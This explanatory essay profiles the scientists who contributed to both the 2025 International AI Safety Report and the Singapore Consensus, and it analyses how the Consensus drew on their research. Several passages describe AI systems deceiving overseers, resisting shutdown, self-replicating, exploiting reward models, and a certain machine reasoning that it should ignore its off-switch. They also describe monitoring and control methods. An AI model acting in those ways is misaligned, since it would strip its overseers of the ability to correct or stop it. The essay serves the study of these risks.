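# The Scientists Behind Both the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus

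## The two documents and the fourteen people they share

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025, "the Report") and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* ("the Consensus") are international documents on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Both cover general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform, or that developers can adapt to perform, a wide range of tasks. The Report, which the UK government published on 29 January 2025, reviews the scientific evidence on what the most capable AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how developers can reduce it. The Consensus, which appeared in Singapore on 8 May 2025, turns part of that review into a list of technical problems for researchers.

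Fourteen people are listed as contributors to both documents. The best known is Yoshua Bengio, a Montréal computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize. He chaired the Report and sat on the committee that planned the Consensus. The Consensus openly builds on the Report, so the two often agree. How much weight that agreement deserves depends partly on how many people worked on both.

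### The Report

The Report began at the AI Safety Summit that the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Thirty nations agreed there to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks from the most advanced AI. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains that the UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver it. The UK AI Safety Institute, a state body that studies and tests advanced models, hosted the secretariat that ran the process. An interim edition came out in May 2024, for the next summit in Seoul. The writers finished the full text on 5 December 2024. It came out in late January 2025, so governments had it before the third summit, in Paris that February.

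The UK government issued the rules for the Report on 1 February 2024 in a short set of principles and procedures, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). In the accompanying press release, it named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for the world's governments, as an inspiration. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but the UK procedures gave one scientist the final decision on the Report, including its wording.

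Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report, decided its scope and picked the writers and advisers, with the secretariat's advice. A group of 28 researchers worked on the text with a scientific lead, Sören Mindermann of Mila, the Quebec AI institute to which Bengio also belongs, and a lead writer, Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center. Another 32 established experts, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, served as senior advisers to guide and support the writers.

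Thirty governments, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated one member of the 33-person Expert Advisory Panel. The panel commented on drafts, and the procedures required it to meet at least twice for each edition. Its members were also to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's membership notice, *International AI Safety Report*. If members could not agree on a passage, the chair decided. A member who still objected after seeing the near-final version could ask for a footnote or appendix recording the disagreement.

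Government nominees commented on drafts, and fourteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu, reviewed the text alongside nineteen civil society bodies. The UK government's description of the content as free of any government or industry influence therefore goes too far if taken literally. The procedures support the narrower but still strong claim that none of these people had a veto, though all of them could object.

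The finished International AI Safety Report covers what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and the techniques for reducing them. The risks include fake content, cyberattacks, unreliable systems, loss of human control, lost jobs and damage to privacy. Under its founding rules, the report doesn't recommend policy, but a minister can learn from it that the evidence for a particular risk is thin.

### The Consensus

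Singapore had held its first Singapore Conference on AI in December 2023, which produced twelve questions about the technology's future. The second, on 26 April 2025, dealt only with safety. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for digital industry and media, organised it with support from the digital ministry. *SCAI 2025* lists the Report and the twelve questions as its starting points. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, Teo (2025), the minister for digital development, told participants they were there to "co-create a roadmap for global AI safety research". She also complained that critical research often fails to reach the policy discussions that need it, and hoped the day's work would feed into a meeting of digital ministers a month later.

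By then an eight-member Expert Planning Committee had prepared a draft. Its members were Bengio, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Ya-Qin Zhang, Max Tegmark, Luke Ong, Tegan Maharaj and Xue Lan. Five writing coordinators looked after the text. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Programme for SCAI 2025* lists an opening keynote by Bengio on the Report and upcoming research directions, followed by sessions on building safe systems, assessing risk and controlling AI, with an hour of smaller topic groups after lunch. The panellist Dong Ting, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), joined the discussion of the conference report, according to CISS's *DONG Ting Attends 2025 Singapore Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

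After the conference, the drafters revised the text using participants' comments. IMDA officials report in *Strengthening global AI Safety* that more than 100 experts from 11 countries took part, while CISS reports nearly a hundred researchers from over a dozen countries. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is dated 8 May, twelve days after the meeting. A hundred people could comment on a text in that time but could hardly write one together, so whoever wrote the first draft probably had an outsized say in the result.

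The Consensus sorts research into three areas based on defence in depth, the engineering principle of using several layers of protection in case one fails.

- Risk assessment covers ways to measure how likely and how severe a harm is, including tests for dangerous abilities, better standards of measurement and secure arrangements for outside auditors.
- Development follows the order of classic safety engineering: specify what a system should do, build it to that specification, then verify that it complies.
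- Control concerns what happens once a system is running. It takes in monitoring, off-switches, the tracking of AI systems and data across the wider economy, and society's ability to absorb accidents and misuse.

The Singapore Consensus also labels some topics "area of mutual interest", meaning work that rival companies or countries might share because each benefits if the other has it. For example, a country that discovers that a new model could help criminals everywhere has reason to warn its rivals. According to the same passage, however, methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be sensitive to share.

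The Report covers only what researchers know, while the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends what they should find out. The Consensus takes parts of its structure from the Report's chapters and addresses its recommendation to laboratories and research funders. It calls itself a "living document", open to further comment.

### Who the fourteen are

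The affiliations below come from the Report's contributor list. Julian Michael and Yi Zeng also have a second affiliation listed after the first, which the conference organisers gave in April 2025. An "individual contributor" is a conference participant whom the Consensus credits with contributing to it.

| Name | Role in the Report | Role in the Consensus | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Expert Planning Committee | Université de Montréal / Mila – Quebec AI Institute |
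| Sören Mindermann | Scientific lead | Writing coordinator | Mila – Quebec AI Institute |
| Stephen Casper | Writing group | Writing coordinator | Massachusetts Institute of Technology |
| Stuart Russell | Senior adviser | Expert Planning Committee | University of California, Berkeley |
| Dawn Song | Senior adviser | Expert Planning Committee | University of California, Berkeley |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Senior adviser | Expert Planning Committee | Tsinghua University |
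| David Dalrymple | Senior adviser | Individual contributor | Advanced Research + Invention Agency, UK |
| Shayne Longpre | Writing group | Individual contributor | Massachusetts Institute of Technology |
| Julian Michael | Writing group | Individual contributor | New York University; later Scale AI |
| Kwan Yee Ng | Writing group | Individual contributor | Concordia AI |
| Yi Zeng | Expert Advisory Panel (China) | Individual contributor | Chinese Academy of Sciences; also Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance |
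| Denise Wong | Expert Advisory Panel (Singapore) | Individual contributor | Infocomm Media Development Authority |
| Benjamin Prud'homme | Secretariat | Individual contributor | Mila – Quebec AI Institute |
| Freya Hempleman | Secretariat | Individual contributor | UK AI Safety Institute |

Not all of them are scientists. Wong is a government official who oversees AI governance policy at IMDA, the agency that organised the conference, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Denise WONG* (2025). Hempleman was the international lead of the Report's secretariat, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Freya HEMPLEMAN* (2025). The Singapore Conference on AI's *Participants of SCAI 2025* (2025) lists Prud'homme as Mila's vice-president of policy, safety and global affairs. Ng belonged to the Report's writing group, but the Singapore Conference on AI's *Kwan Yee NG* (2025) describes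 her as a senior program manager at Concordia AI, an organisation in China that works on AI safety and governance. The other ten mainly do or direct research.

Michael moved from a university to a company between the publication of the two documents. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Julian MICHAEL* (2025) lists him as head of the safety, evaluations and alignment lab at Scale AI, an American firm that supplies data and testing to AI developers. The conference's *Yi ZENG* (2025) lists Zeng as both a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and dean of the newer Beijing institute.

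### Counting the overlap

The Report credits 96 experts: the chair, 33 panel members, the scientific lead, the lead writer, 28 members of the writing group and 32 senior advisers. The UK government rounds this up to 100 on its website. The 96 do not include the ten secretariat staff. Twelve of the 96 reappear in the Consensus: the chair, the scientific lead, two panel members, four writers and four senior advisers. Privitera, the lead writer, does not. Two of the secretariat staff also appear in the Consensus, which brings the total to fourteen.

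The overlap is far less even in the Consensus. Twelve people held leading roles there, either on the planning committee, as writing coordinators or, in one case, as both. Six of them had worked on the Report: Bengio, Russell, Song and Zhang on the committee, and Mindermann and Casper among the coordinators. Of the roughly 100 other people listed, only eight had, or about one in twelve. The numbers are small, and some of the Report's contributors would naturally be recruited to plan a conference meant to build on it. Still, they were concentrated in the groups where the first draft took shape.

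The printed Consensus names all fourteen people, but its author list on arXiv, a preprint server, leaves out Dalrymple, Longpre and Hempleman. Using that list gives eleven shared names, ten of them from the Report's 96 experts. The organisers regarded at least two of the missing three as contributors, since Hempleman's page describes her as one and the Singapore Conference on AI's *David DALRYMPLE* (2025) describes him as one. Submitters to arXiv enter the author list separately from the document, so the omissions may be a clerical error.

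Nitarshan Rajkumar comes closest to joining the fourteen, and a looser rule would include him. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Nitarshan RAJKUMAR* (2025) presents him as a contributor and describes him as a doctoral candidate at Cambridge who had earlier advised the UK's technology secretary and co-founded the AI Safety Institute. The Report lists him only under "Special Thanks", among people whose support and comments the secretariat appreciated. He has no role in its contributor list, so he is not one of the fourteen.

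An exact-text search can also miss a match when a name is spelled differently. Teo thanked "Zhang Yaqin", whom the Report calls Ya-Qin Zhang.

### What a listed name means

Under the UK procedures, the Report's writers and advisers take "shared credit" for it, but they do not vouch for every sentence. The *International AI Safety Report* states in a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the chair, of any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of the governments that supported it. The experts add in their introduction that they still disagree on several questions, some of them major. Bengio is responsible for the whole Report. The contributor list does not match people to chapters. It shows that Casper was a writer and Dalrymple an adviser, but not which passages Casper drafted or whether Dalrymple's advice changed any of the text.

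Whether contributors speak for their institutions matters more for the officials than for the professors. China nominated Zeng and Singapore nominated Wong, but their seats on the panel did not make the Report Chinese or Singaporean policy. The Consensus similarly states that people contributed in their individual capacities, so Wong's name does not bind her agency, even though the agency ran the conference, and Michael's does not bind Scale AI.

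The organisers described the aim of the Singapore Consensus as substantial agreement on which technical research areas are important, which is less than the word "consensus" might suggest. People can agree on research areas while disagreeing about the dangers themselves. The Consensus repeats the Report's finding that expert opinion varies greatly on loss of control, in which AI systems escape human control with no clear way to regain it. Some experts think this implausible and others think it likely. The Consensus treats the disagreement as a reason to develop better methods of assessing the risk, which contributors on either side could endorse.

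## Bengio, Mindermann and Casper as leaders and drafters

Among the scientists who worked on both documents, Yoshua Bengio, Sören Mindermann and Stephen Casper were the best placed to carry material from the Report into the Consensus. All three helped to write or direct the Report, then worked on the Consensus before most participants saw it. Neither document records who drafted which passage, so evidence of their influence has to come from their roles, a comparison of the two texts and the places where the Consensus relies on their research.

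### What each of them did

In December 2024, after the writers had finished the *International AI Safety Report*, OpenAI announced early test results for a new model called o3. Bengio, who as chair was responsible for the whole Report, added a note explaining that o3 had done far better than any earlier model on several hard tests, including a test of abstract reasoning that he had thought out of reach until recently. He asked readers to keep this in mind when reading the Report's risk assessments, and called evidence on the safety implications an urgent research priority. Three months later he opened the Singapore conference, whose draft he had helped prepare as a member of the Expert Planning Committee.

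Mindermann was the Report's scientific lead and its contact for questions about content. Just after finishing work on the Report, he became one of the five writing coordinators of the Consensus, where he is the only contributor with the "International AI Safety Report" listed as an affiliation, alongside Mila. Casper, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the same move from the Report's writing group. The other three coordinators were Max Tegmark of MIT and two officials at the Singapore agency that ran the conference, Vanessa Wilfred and Wan Sie Lee.

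### From the Report's chapters to the Consensus

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes itself as a synthesis of the Report and other recent research agendas, of which it names thirteen. These include agendas from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Safety Institute, and a 2024 article in *Science* that Bengio and Mindermann co-wrote. The drafters took their subject, general-purpose AI, and their layered approach to safety from the Report. They matched each of the Consensus's three parts to a chapter of the Report and printed the chapter number under the part's title.

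All three chapters come from the Report's section on managing risk. The table compares what they cover with what the drafters made of them.

| Part of the Consensus | Chapter of the Report | Kept | Dropped or cut back | Added or expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 3.3, risk identification and assessment | Standard tests, trials with real users, outside audits, forecasting methods from other industries | Public involvement in finding risks; who should be responsible for which checks | The science of measurement; how often systems use dangerous abilities; loss of control |
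| Development | 3.4.1, training more trustworthy models | Badly specified goals, false statements, resistance to malicious prompts, removal of dangerous knowledge | The cost and quality of human feedback | Conflicts between people's preferences; copying of one model by another; failures among several AI systems |
| Control | 3.4.2, monitoring and intervention | Labels for AI-generated content, output filters, human overrides, monitoring through hardware | Teaching the public to recognise fakes | Off-switches, emergency response, control of systems more capable than people, society's resilience |

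The drafters evidently worked from the Report's text as well as its headings, because the Singapore Consensus repeats two of the Report's comparisons. Chapter 3.3 of the Report compares trials of AI systems with the testing of new drugs, which starts in limited conditions and gradually becomes more realistic. Chapter 3.4.2 defends watermarks, hidden patterns that identify AI-generated content, by pointing out that fingerprints are also easy to remove but still help detectives.

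The Consensus excludes policy research, which explains several of the cuts. It omits the Report's discussion of legal protection for outsiders who test AI systems, access arranged by governments, and how to divide responsibility between developers, users and auditors. Other cuts are harder to explain this way. Chapter 3.3 of the Report describes "crowd audits", in which ordinary users search for harms in AI products, and discusses how the make-up of a testing team affects what it finds. Both are research methods, but the risk-assessment part of the Consensus reduces the subject to a brief call for "inclusion".

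Chapter 3.4.3 of the International AI Safety Report covers technical ways to protect personal data, such as adding noise during training so that a model learns little about any one person. The Singapore Consensus pairs none of its sections with that chapter and mentions privacy only in passing.

The Singapore Consensus gives much more room to highly capable systems than the Report does. The Report covers "scalable oversight", a family of methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check, in its chapter on training. The drafters moved it to the part on control, under a heading on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans) and superintelligence, alongside work on confining AI systems and making them accept shutdown. The three men's interests may have encouraged this shift, as may the thirteen other agendas, several of which came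 from organisations that study these problems.

### Loss of control: from disagreement to research task

The treatment of loss of control shows how the evidence in the International AI Safety Report connects to the research agenda in the Singapore Consensus. Chapter 2.2.3 of the Report distinguishes two ways loss of control might happen. People might passively hand decisions to systems that are too fast or complicated to check, or stop checking them. Or a system might actively undermine control, for example by hiding what it is doing or making itself difficult to shut down.

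The International AI Safety Report concentrates on active loss of control. In its analysis, the likelihood of this depends on whether AI systems will become able to undermine human control and, if so, whether they would use that ability.

On the first question, the report lists ten relevant abilities, including deception, persuasion, cyberattack and self-replication. Tests had found rudimentary forms of several, but experts agreed that existing systems could not escape human control. On the second, the report explains how training can produce behaviour that nobody intended. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI system for picking up a coin in a video game. The coin initially appeared in one place, and the system learned to go there. When the researchers moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot. Whether such failures foreshadow dangerous ones is a matter of judgement,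 and the executive summary records that experts disagree about loss of control. Some think it implausible, some think it likely, and others consider the likelihood modest but the possible harm serious enough to deserve attention.

Song and colleagues copy that passage word for word into their section on loss-of-control risk. They leave out the Report's next sentence, about how research is gradually advancing the debate, and instead cite a statement, signed by Bengio among others, that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement is an odd choice because the drafters introduce it as an example of differing opinions, although it expresses only one, and call it recent, although it dates from May 2023. Their call for better ways to assess the risk does not depend on it.

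The drafters make this task more specific by asking researchers to measure both AI systems' abilities to undermine control and their "propensities", meaning how often and why the systems use those abilities against their developers' wishes. This follows the Report's two questions. The drafters also propose estimating each promising control method's probability of success. Their example is nested oversight, in which a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. If each of three steps works 90 per cent of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain works about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A developer can compare that figure with an agreed safety limit, which is impossible with a general statement that experts disagree.

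Better measurement would probably settle only part of the dispute. Tests can show what present systems do, but they cannot determine how fast AI will progress, and the Report held that much also depended on that speed. It considered sufficiently dangerous abilities unlikely within several years unless progress were extremely rapid, in which case it could not rule them out.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) no longer quote the disagreement in the 2026 Consensus's section on loss of control. They cite experiments on specific warning signs, including self-replication and resistance to shutdown, but acknowledge that assessing the risk is still more a matter of prediction than an empirical science. They also consider two routes to loss of control that the 2025 section barely explored, in which people deliberately release highly autonomous systems or AI gradually gains economic, cultural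 and political influence. They still judge current systems incapable of causing a full loss of control. The section gives no new evidence on expert opinion, so the quotation's removal doesn't indicate that the experts now agree.

### Their own research in the Consensus

Bengio's main contribution is "Scientist AI", which he and his co-authors proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). A Scientist AI would only explain and predict, unlike the agents most companies are trying to build, which pursue goals by taking actions. One part of it would form theories to explain its observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer.

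The Singapore Consensus suggests using such a system as a guardrail. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that it would violate any plausible interpretation of the safety rules. If the probability is too high, the guardrail blocks the action. It matters that the system considers several theories. For example, it might give 90 per cent credence to a theory under which an action has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm, and 10 per cent to a rival theory under which the chance is 50 per cent. The overall chance of harm is then about 5 per cent. A guardrail with a limit of 1 per cent would block the action, even though it is almost certainly safe under the more likely theory.

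Ashby's law, which the control part of the Consensus also cites, poses a serious difficulty for this approach. Under this principle from the study of control systems, a controller must generally be at least as complex as whatever it controls. A guardrail for a very capable agent would therefore have to be very capable itself, and its designers would have to keep it from becoming an agent.

The Report had been more cautious about these ideas. Its chapter on training discusses non-agentic AI and mathematical guarantees of safety, but stresses that nobody had yet demonstrated practically useful guarantees for general-purpose AI, and cites an earlier paper by Bengio and colleagues on the open questions. In the Consensus's guardrail passage, Song and colleagues write that certain approaches could guarantee the detection of unsafe actions, within calculable margins of error, and they cite only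 Bengio's 2025 paper for this. The Consensus includes a caveat like the Report's in a section on verification, but it still describes the proposal by Bengio, a member of its planning committee, more favorably than the Report did.

Mindermann's cited work is a mathematical result. With Stuart Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), he asked whether an observer could work out what people want from what they do. The difficulty is that behaviour depends on two hidden things, a person's goals and their way of pursuing them. Write the goals as a reward function *R*, the method of pursuing them as a planner *p*, and the resulting behaviour as π. Then

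*p*(*R*) = π,

and the observer sees only π. Consider a man who keeps smoking. Perhaps he wants to smoke and acts rationally. Perhaps he wants to stop and plans badly. He might even want the opposite of everything he does and be perfectly irrational, or want nothing and act from habit. Each explanation fits everything he has ever done, and more observation of the same kind will not separate them.

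Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. The absurd explanations are about as simple as possible, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account has to describe the man's desires and his weaknesses separately, so it will probably be more complicated. People understand one another because they assume a good deal about how human beings think. An AI system would need similar assumptions, which it could not get from behaviour alone.

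The drafters cite this result to support a somewhat different claim, that it is hard to align AI with even one person because human preferences change, depend on context and contradict each other. The theorem supports their conclusion, but it would apply equally to someone whose preferences never changed. Their suggested remedies, such as systems that adapt as a user's preferences change, do not solve the underlying problem, because such systems would still need an assumption about how the user's actions reflect their wishes.

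The same sentence of the Consensus cites Casper and colleagues' *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The method in the title is a standard way to train chatbots. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. Casper and his co-authors found problems at every stage. Raters make mistakes and can't reliably judge difficult work, a single predictor hides disagreements between raters, and a model can learn to exploit the predictor's errors. They separate problems that better technique might solve from those that will remain as long as developers rely on this method. The Report's writers had cited the paper for a simpler point, that the limits of human attention and understanding also limit the quality of the AI systems people train.

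Casper's work on audits had a more direct effect on the agenda. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which he co-wrote, argues that auditors learn too little if they can only send a model questions and read its answers. Auditors can find more if they can also examine the model's internal workings, modify it, and see documents about how its developer built and tested it. The Report cites the paper three times in one paragraph on outside access. It also describes "secure enclaves", protected computing environments that could keep a model's parameters hidden from auditors and the details of an audit hidden from developers.

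The Consensus presents that possibility as an ideal called "double-blindness", citing Casper's paper among others. The ideal prevents auditors from seeing a model's parameters directly, but it is compatible with Casper's call for more access if auditors can run tests on the model's internals through a secure system without being able to copy them. The remaining work is largely engineering, though the drafters also leave open how much access each kind of test requires.

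A third paper by Casper and colleagues, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), has become more prominent. The 2025 drafters cite it for the observation that AI developers make little use of risk-analysis methods common in other industries. The 2026 Consensus cites it when discussing the "evidence dilemma", the Report's term for the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late. The earlier text warned that waiting could leave society unprepared, while the new one cites the paper to warn that waiting can lead to the systematic neglect of some risks.

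Casper's papers were relevant to the topics, and the one on feedback had appeared in a journal and the one on audits in conference proceedings. The Report had already used his papers, but that is weaker support than it looks because Casper was one of its writers.

### Posts since 2025

The three men's roles diverged in the next editions. Bengio chaired the 2026 Report, published that February. Mindermann was scientific adviser to the chair during the planning phase, from February to July 2025, and then a consultant to the team (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers, and Casper remained in the writing group.

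In his foreword to the 2026 Report, Bengio wrote that the pace of AI progress "raises daunting challenges" but that working with so many experts had left him hopeful. He also explained that the team had added more specific scenarios and forecasts, to help policymakers think about an uncertain future, and had narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", those that arise from the most advanced AI. This left bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered, outside the report's focus.

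The subject was narrowed partly to complement the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio now co-chairs. The UN General Assembly created the 40-member panel in August 2025 to assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects each year. Like the Report, the panel summarises research without prescribing policy. Bengio's leading role in both assessments should make it easier to divide the work between them, but it also means that any agreement between them will not be fully independent.

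Mindermann and Casper took on more responsibility in Singapore as lead writers of the 2026 Consensus, published in July, together with Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI. Bengio sat on its 14-member steering committee. The 2026 Consensus lists Mindermann at the University of Cambridge and Casper at Harvard University, whereas the 2026 Report had listed them at Mila and MIT five months earlier. The Consensus lists Bengio only at Mila, while the Report also lists him at the Université de Montréal and at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop safer, non-agentic AI.

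In the 2026 Consensus, the lead writers did not fully update the references to the Report. The first two parts still refer readers to chapters 3.3 and 3.4.1, which are numbers from the 2025 edition. In the 2026 Report, chapter 3.3 covers technical safeguards and there is no 3.4.1. The writers also turned a short section at the end of the 2025 Consensus, on society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse, into a fourth main part, which brings the two documents closer together. The 2026 Report had given the same subject its own chapter in February, although the Singapore drafters attribute their decision to the growing number of incidents.

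## Six other researchers and their work in the Consensus

The Consensus also cites work by six other researchers in the shared group, though this doesn't mean that any of them wrote the passages that cite it. Stuart Russell, Dawn Song and Ya-Qin Zhang advised on the Report and then helped plan the Consensus. David Dalrymple also advised on the Report, and Julian Michael and Shayne Longpre helped write it. All three were individual contributors to the Consensus.

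### Stuart Russell and assistance games

Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and directs its Center for Human-Compatible AI. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) still listed him in both posts in November 2026. He returned as a senior adviser to the 2026 Report and a member of the 2026 Consensus's steering committee.

Much of Russell's safety research starts from an objection to how engineers usually build AI. They give a system a fixed goal, and the system looks for the best way to reach it. This works for a laboratory robot that can only roll to the lift and greet visitors, because its designers can foresee most of what it might do. A more powerful system can do serious damage if its goal leaves something out. Both Russell and the Consensus compare this to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and got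 exactly what he asked for.

Russell's alternative is the assistance game, which he set out with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In the version described in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a person and a robot take turns acting in a shared environment. Both try to achieve the person's goal, but only the person knows it, so the robot has to infer it from the person's actions. The person can also choose actions that make the goal clearer, as a teacher would.

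Consider a software assistant that finds a cheaper flight and could rebook its user's trip immediately. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the user would welcome the change, which would then be worth 10 points to the user. There is a 40 per cent chance that the user needs the original arrival time, in which case the change would cost 10 points. Leaving the booking alone is worth nothing either way. Rebooking at once has an expected value of

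0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the assistant asks first, the user accepts a good change and refuses a bad one. The expected value is then

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Asking is better by 4 points, and remains better even if the interruption costs the user a point or two. The advantage depends on how sure the assistant is and how reliably the user answers:

| Assistant's estimate that the change is good | How often the user answers correctly | Value of acting at once | Value of asking first |
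|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Always | 2 | 6 |
| 60% | 80% of the time | 2 | 4 |
| 60% | 50% of the time | 2 | 1 |
| 100% | Always | 10 | 10 |
| 100% | 80% of the time | 10 | 8 |

The same reasoning applies to switching a machine off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, analyses a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person stop it. The paper proves that if the person always chooses correctly, letting the person decide is never worse for the robot, and is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The robot has a reason to leave its off-switch alone because a person who presses it gives it information about what people want.

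The last row of the table shows the dangerous case, in which a machine is certain of its goal and thinks people sometimes make mistakes. By its own estimate, the machine will do better if it ignores them. Sometimes it should. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off-switch. But a machine that is wrongly certain would reason the same way, so the safety of the design depends on the machine remaining unsure about the things it might have got wrong. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), standard neural networks are poorly suited to this because they make deterministic predictions of what people prefer, without representing how uncertain those predictions are.

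*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection. An assistance game assumes the person has a "true utility function", a consistent scale on which every outcome has a value. Someone choosing between a career abroad and caring for a parent may have no such scale. Even a machine that is very unsure how that person weighs the two could be wrong to assume there is an answer.

In 2025, Song and colleagues recommended assistance games as a way for systems to learn goals that users haven't fully specified. In the 2026 Consensus, Bengio and colleagues added a warning, absent in 2025, that researchers still don't know how to define a user's true goals when preferences are incomplete or change under influence. This is an improvement, since an assistant could make its own job easier by influencing its user's preferences.

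Assistance games are also hard to solve, because the machine has to plan while considering a huge number of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which Russell co-wrote, made progress on this in the game Minecraft. The researchers trained an assistant to help people build houses without being told the design, and it reduced the number of actions the people had to take. A house in Minecraft is still much easier to specify than most of what people want from a general-purpose assistant.

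Russell no longer likes the word "alignment", the usual name for making AI pursue what people want. In an October 2026 interview, he said he had first used the term in 2014 and now regretted it, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian summary. He thinks the word encourages people to aim for machines that know exactly what humans want, which he considers unattainable, and to treat alignment as something engineers can finish before leaving a system to run. In another interview, reported in Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he proposed that a machine that lacks information should put humanity's interests ahead of its user's. The flight example doesn't cover this, because it involves only the user's interests.

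### David Dalrymple and guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple works on mathematical methods for making AI safe. When both documents appeared, he directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious and risky research. He is not listed as a contributor to either 2026 edition.

The Consensus relies on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Dalrymple wrote with Bengio, Russell, Max Tegmark and others. Three of the eight people on the planning committee were therefore among its authors. The paper proposes that developers should have to prove an AI system safe, as engineers do for some aircraft software, instead of testing it and hoping the tests covered enough. The proof requires three components:

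- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks a proof that the system will meet the specification if the world model is right.

For an AI system that controls a patient's insulin, the world model would predict how each dose changes the patient's blood sugar. The specification might require the chance of dangerously low blood sugar on any day to stay below 1 in 100,000. The verifier would check a proof that the system's dosing rules keep the risk within that limit in every situation the model covers.

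The condition about the world model matters a great deal. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model omits something important, such as another drug the patient takes, the overall chance of harm could be as high as about 1 in 100. That is a thousand times the limit in the specification, and a better proof wouldn't help, because the proof contains no mistake. Insulin is a fairly easy case, since doctors know what they want to avoid and can measure it. For a general-purpose system that talks to millions of people, the world model would have to predict human behaviour, and somebody would have to define harm mathematically.

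Song and colleagues describe several less ambitious ways to use these ideas. One is to extract part of what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify. They compare the network to a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but couldn't write down how she recognises her mother. Another way is to build systems from small verified parts, starting with the hardware. Developers could also seek guarantees for only some parts of a system, leaving people less to supervise.

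The 2025 Consensus gave "guaranteed safety by design" its own section but cautioned, under verification, that existing methods cannot provide strong assurance about how the most advanced systems will behave. Bengio and colleagues repeated that judgement in July 2026 and called the methods neither common nor practical for such systems. They also dropped the separate section and reduced Dalrymple's approach to a sentence under verification.

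### Julian Michael and the debate experiment

Michael studies language models and how people can supervise them. He moved from New York University to Scale AI between the two documents, and neither 2026 edition lists him. Song and colleagues cite his research on debate as a method of scalable oversight.

Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate for this purpose in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge who knows less than either of them. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so the judge could find the right answer without being able to work it out alone.

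Michael and his colleagues tested this with people in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They used difficult questions about long stories. Each question had one correct and one incorrect answer, and one debater argued for each. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could see only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. For comparison, the researchers ran "consultancies", in which the judge questioned a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer in half of the sessions.

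Judges chose correctly in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Debates were also about a third shorter. The different causes of the errors may matter more for the future than the ten-point gap. In debates, 46 per cent of the judges' errors followed from mistakes by the honest debater, which a more skilful debater might avoid. In consultancies, 52 per cent came from experts hiding the relevant evidence, which more skilful experts would probably do better. A comparison with AI debaters, which were less skilled than the people, suggested the same pattern.

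An important limitation of the experiment is that the judges, though they lacked information, were as intelligent as the debaters and could understand any quotation they were shown. A person judging two systems that reason far better than any human might not be able to follow the decisive argument.

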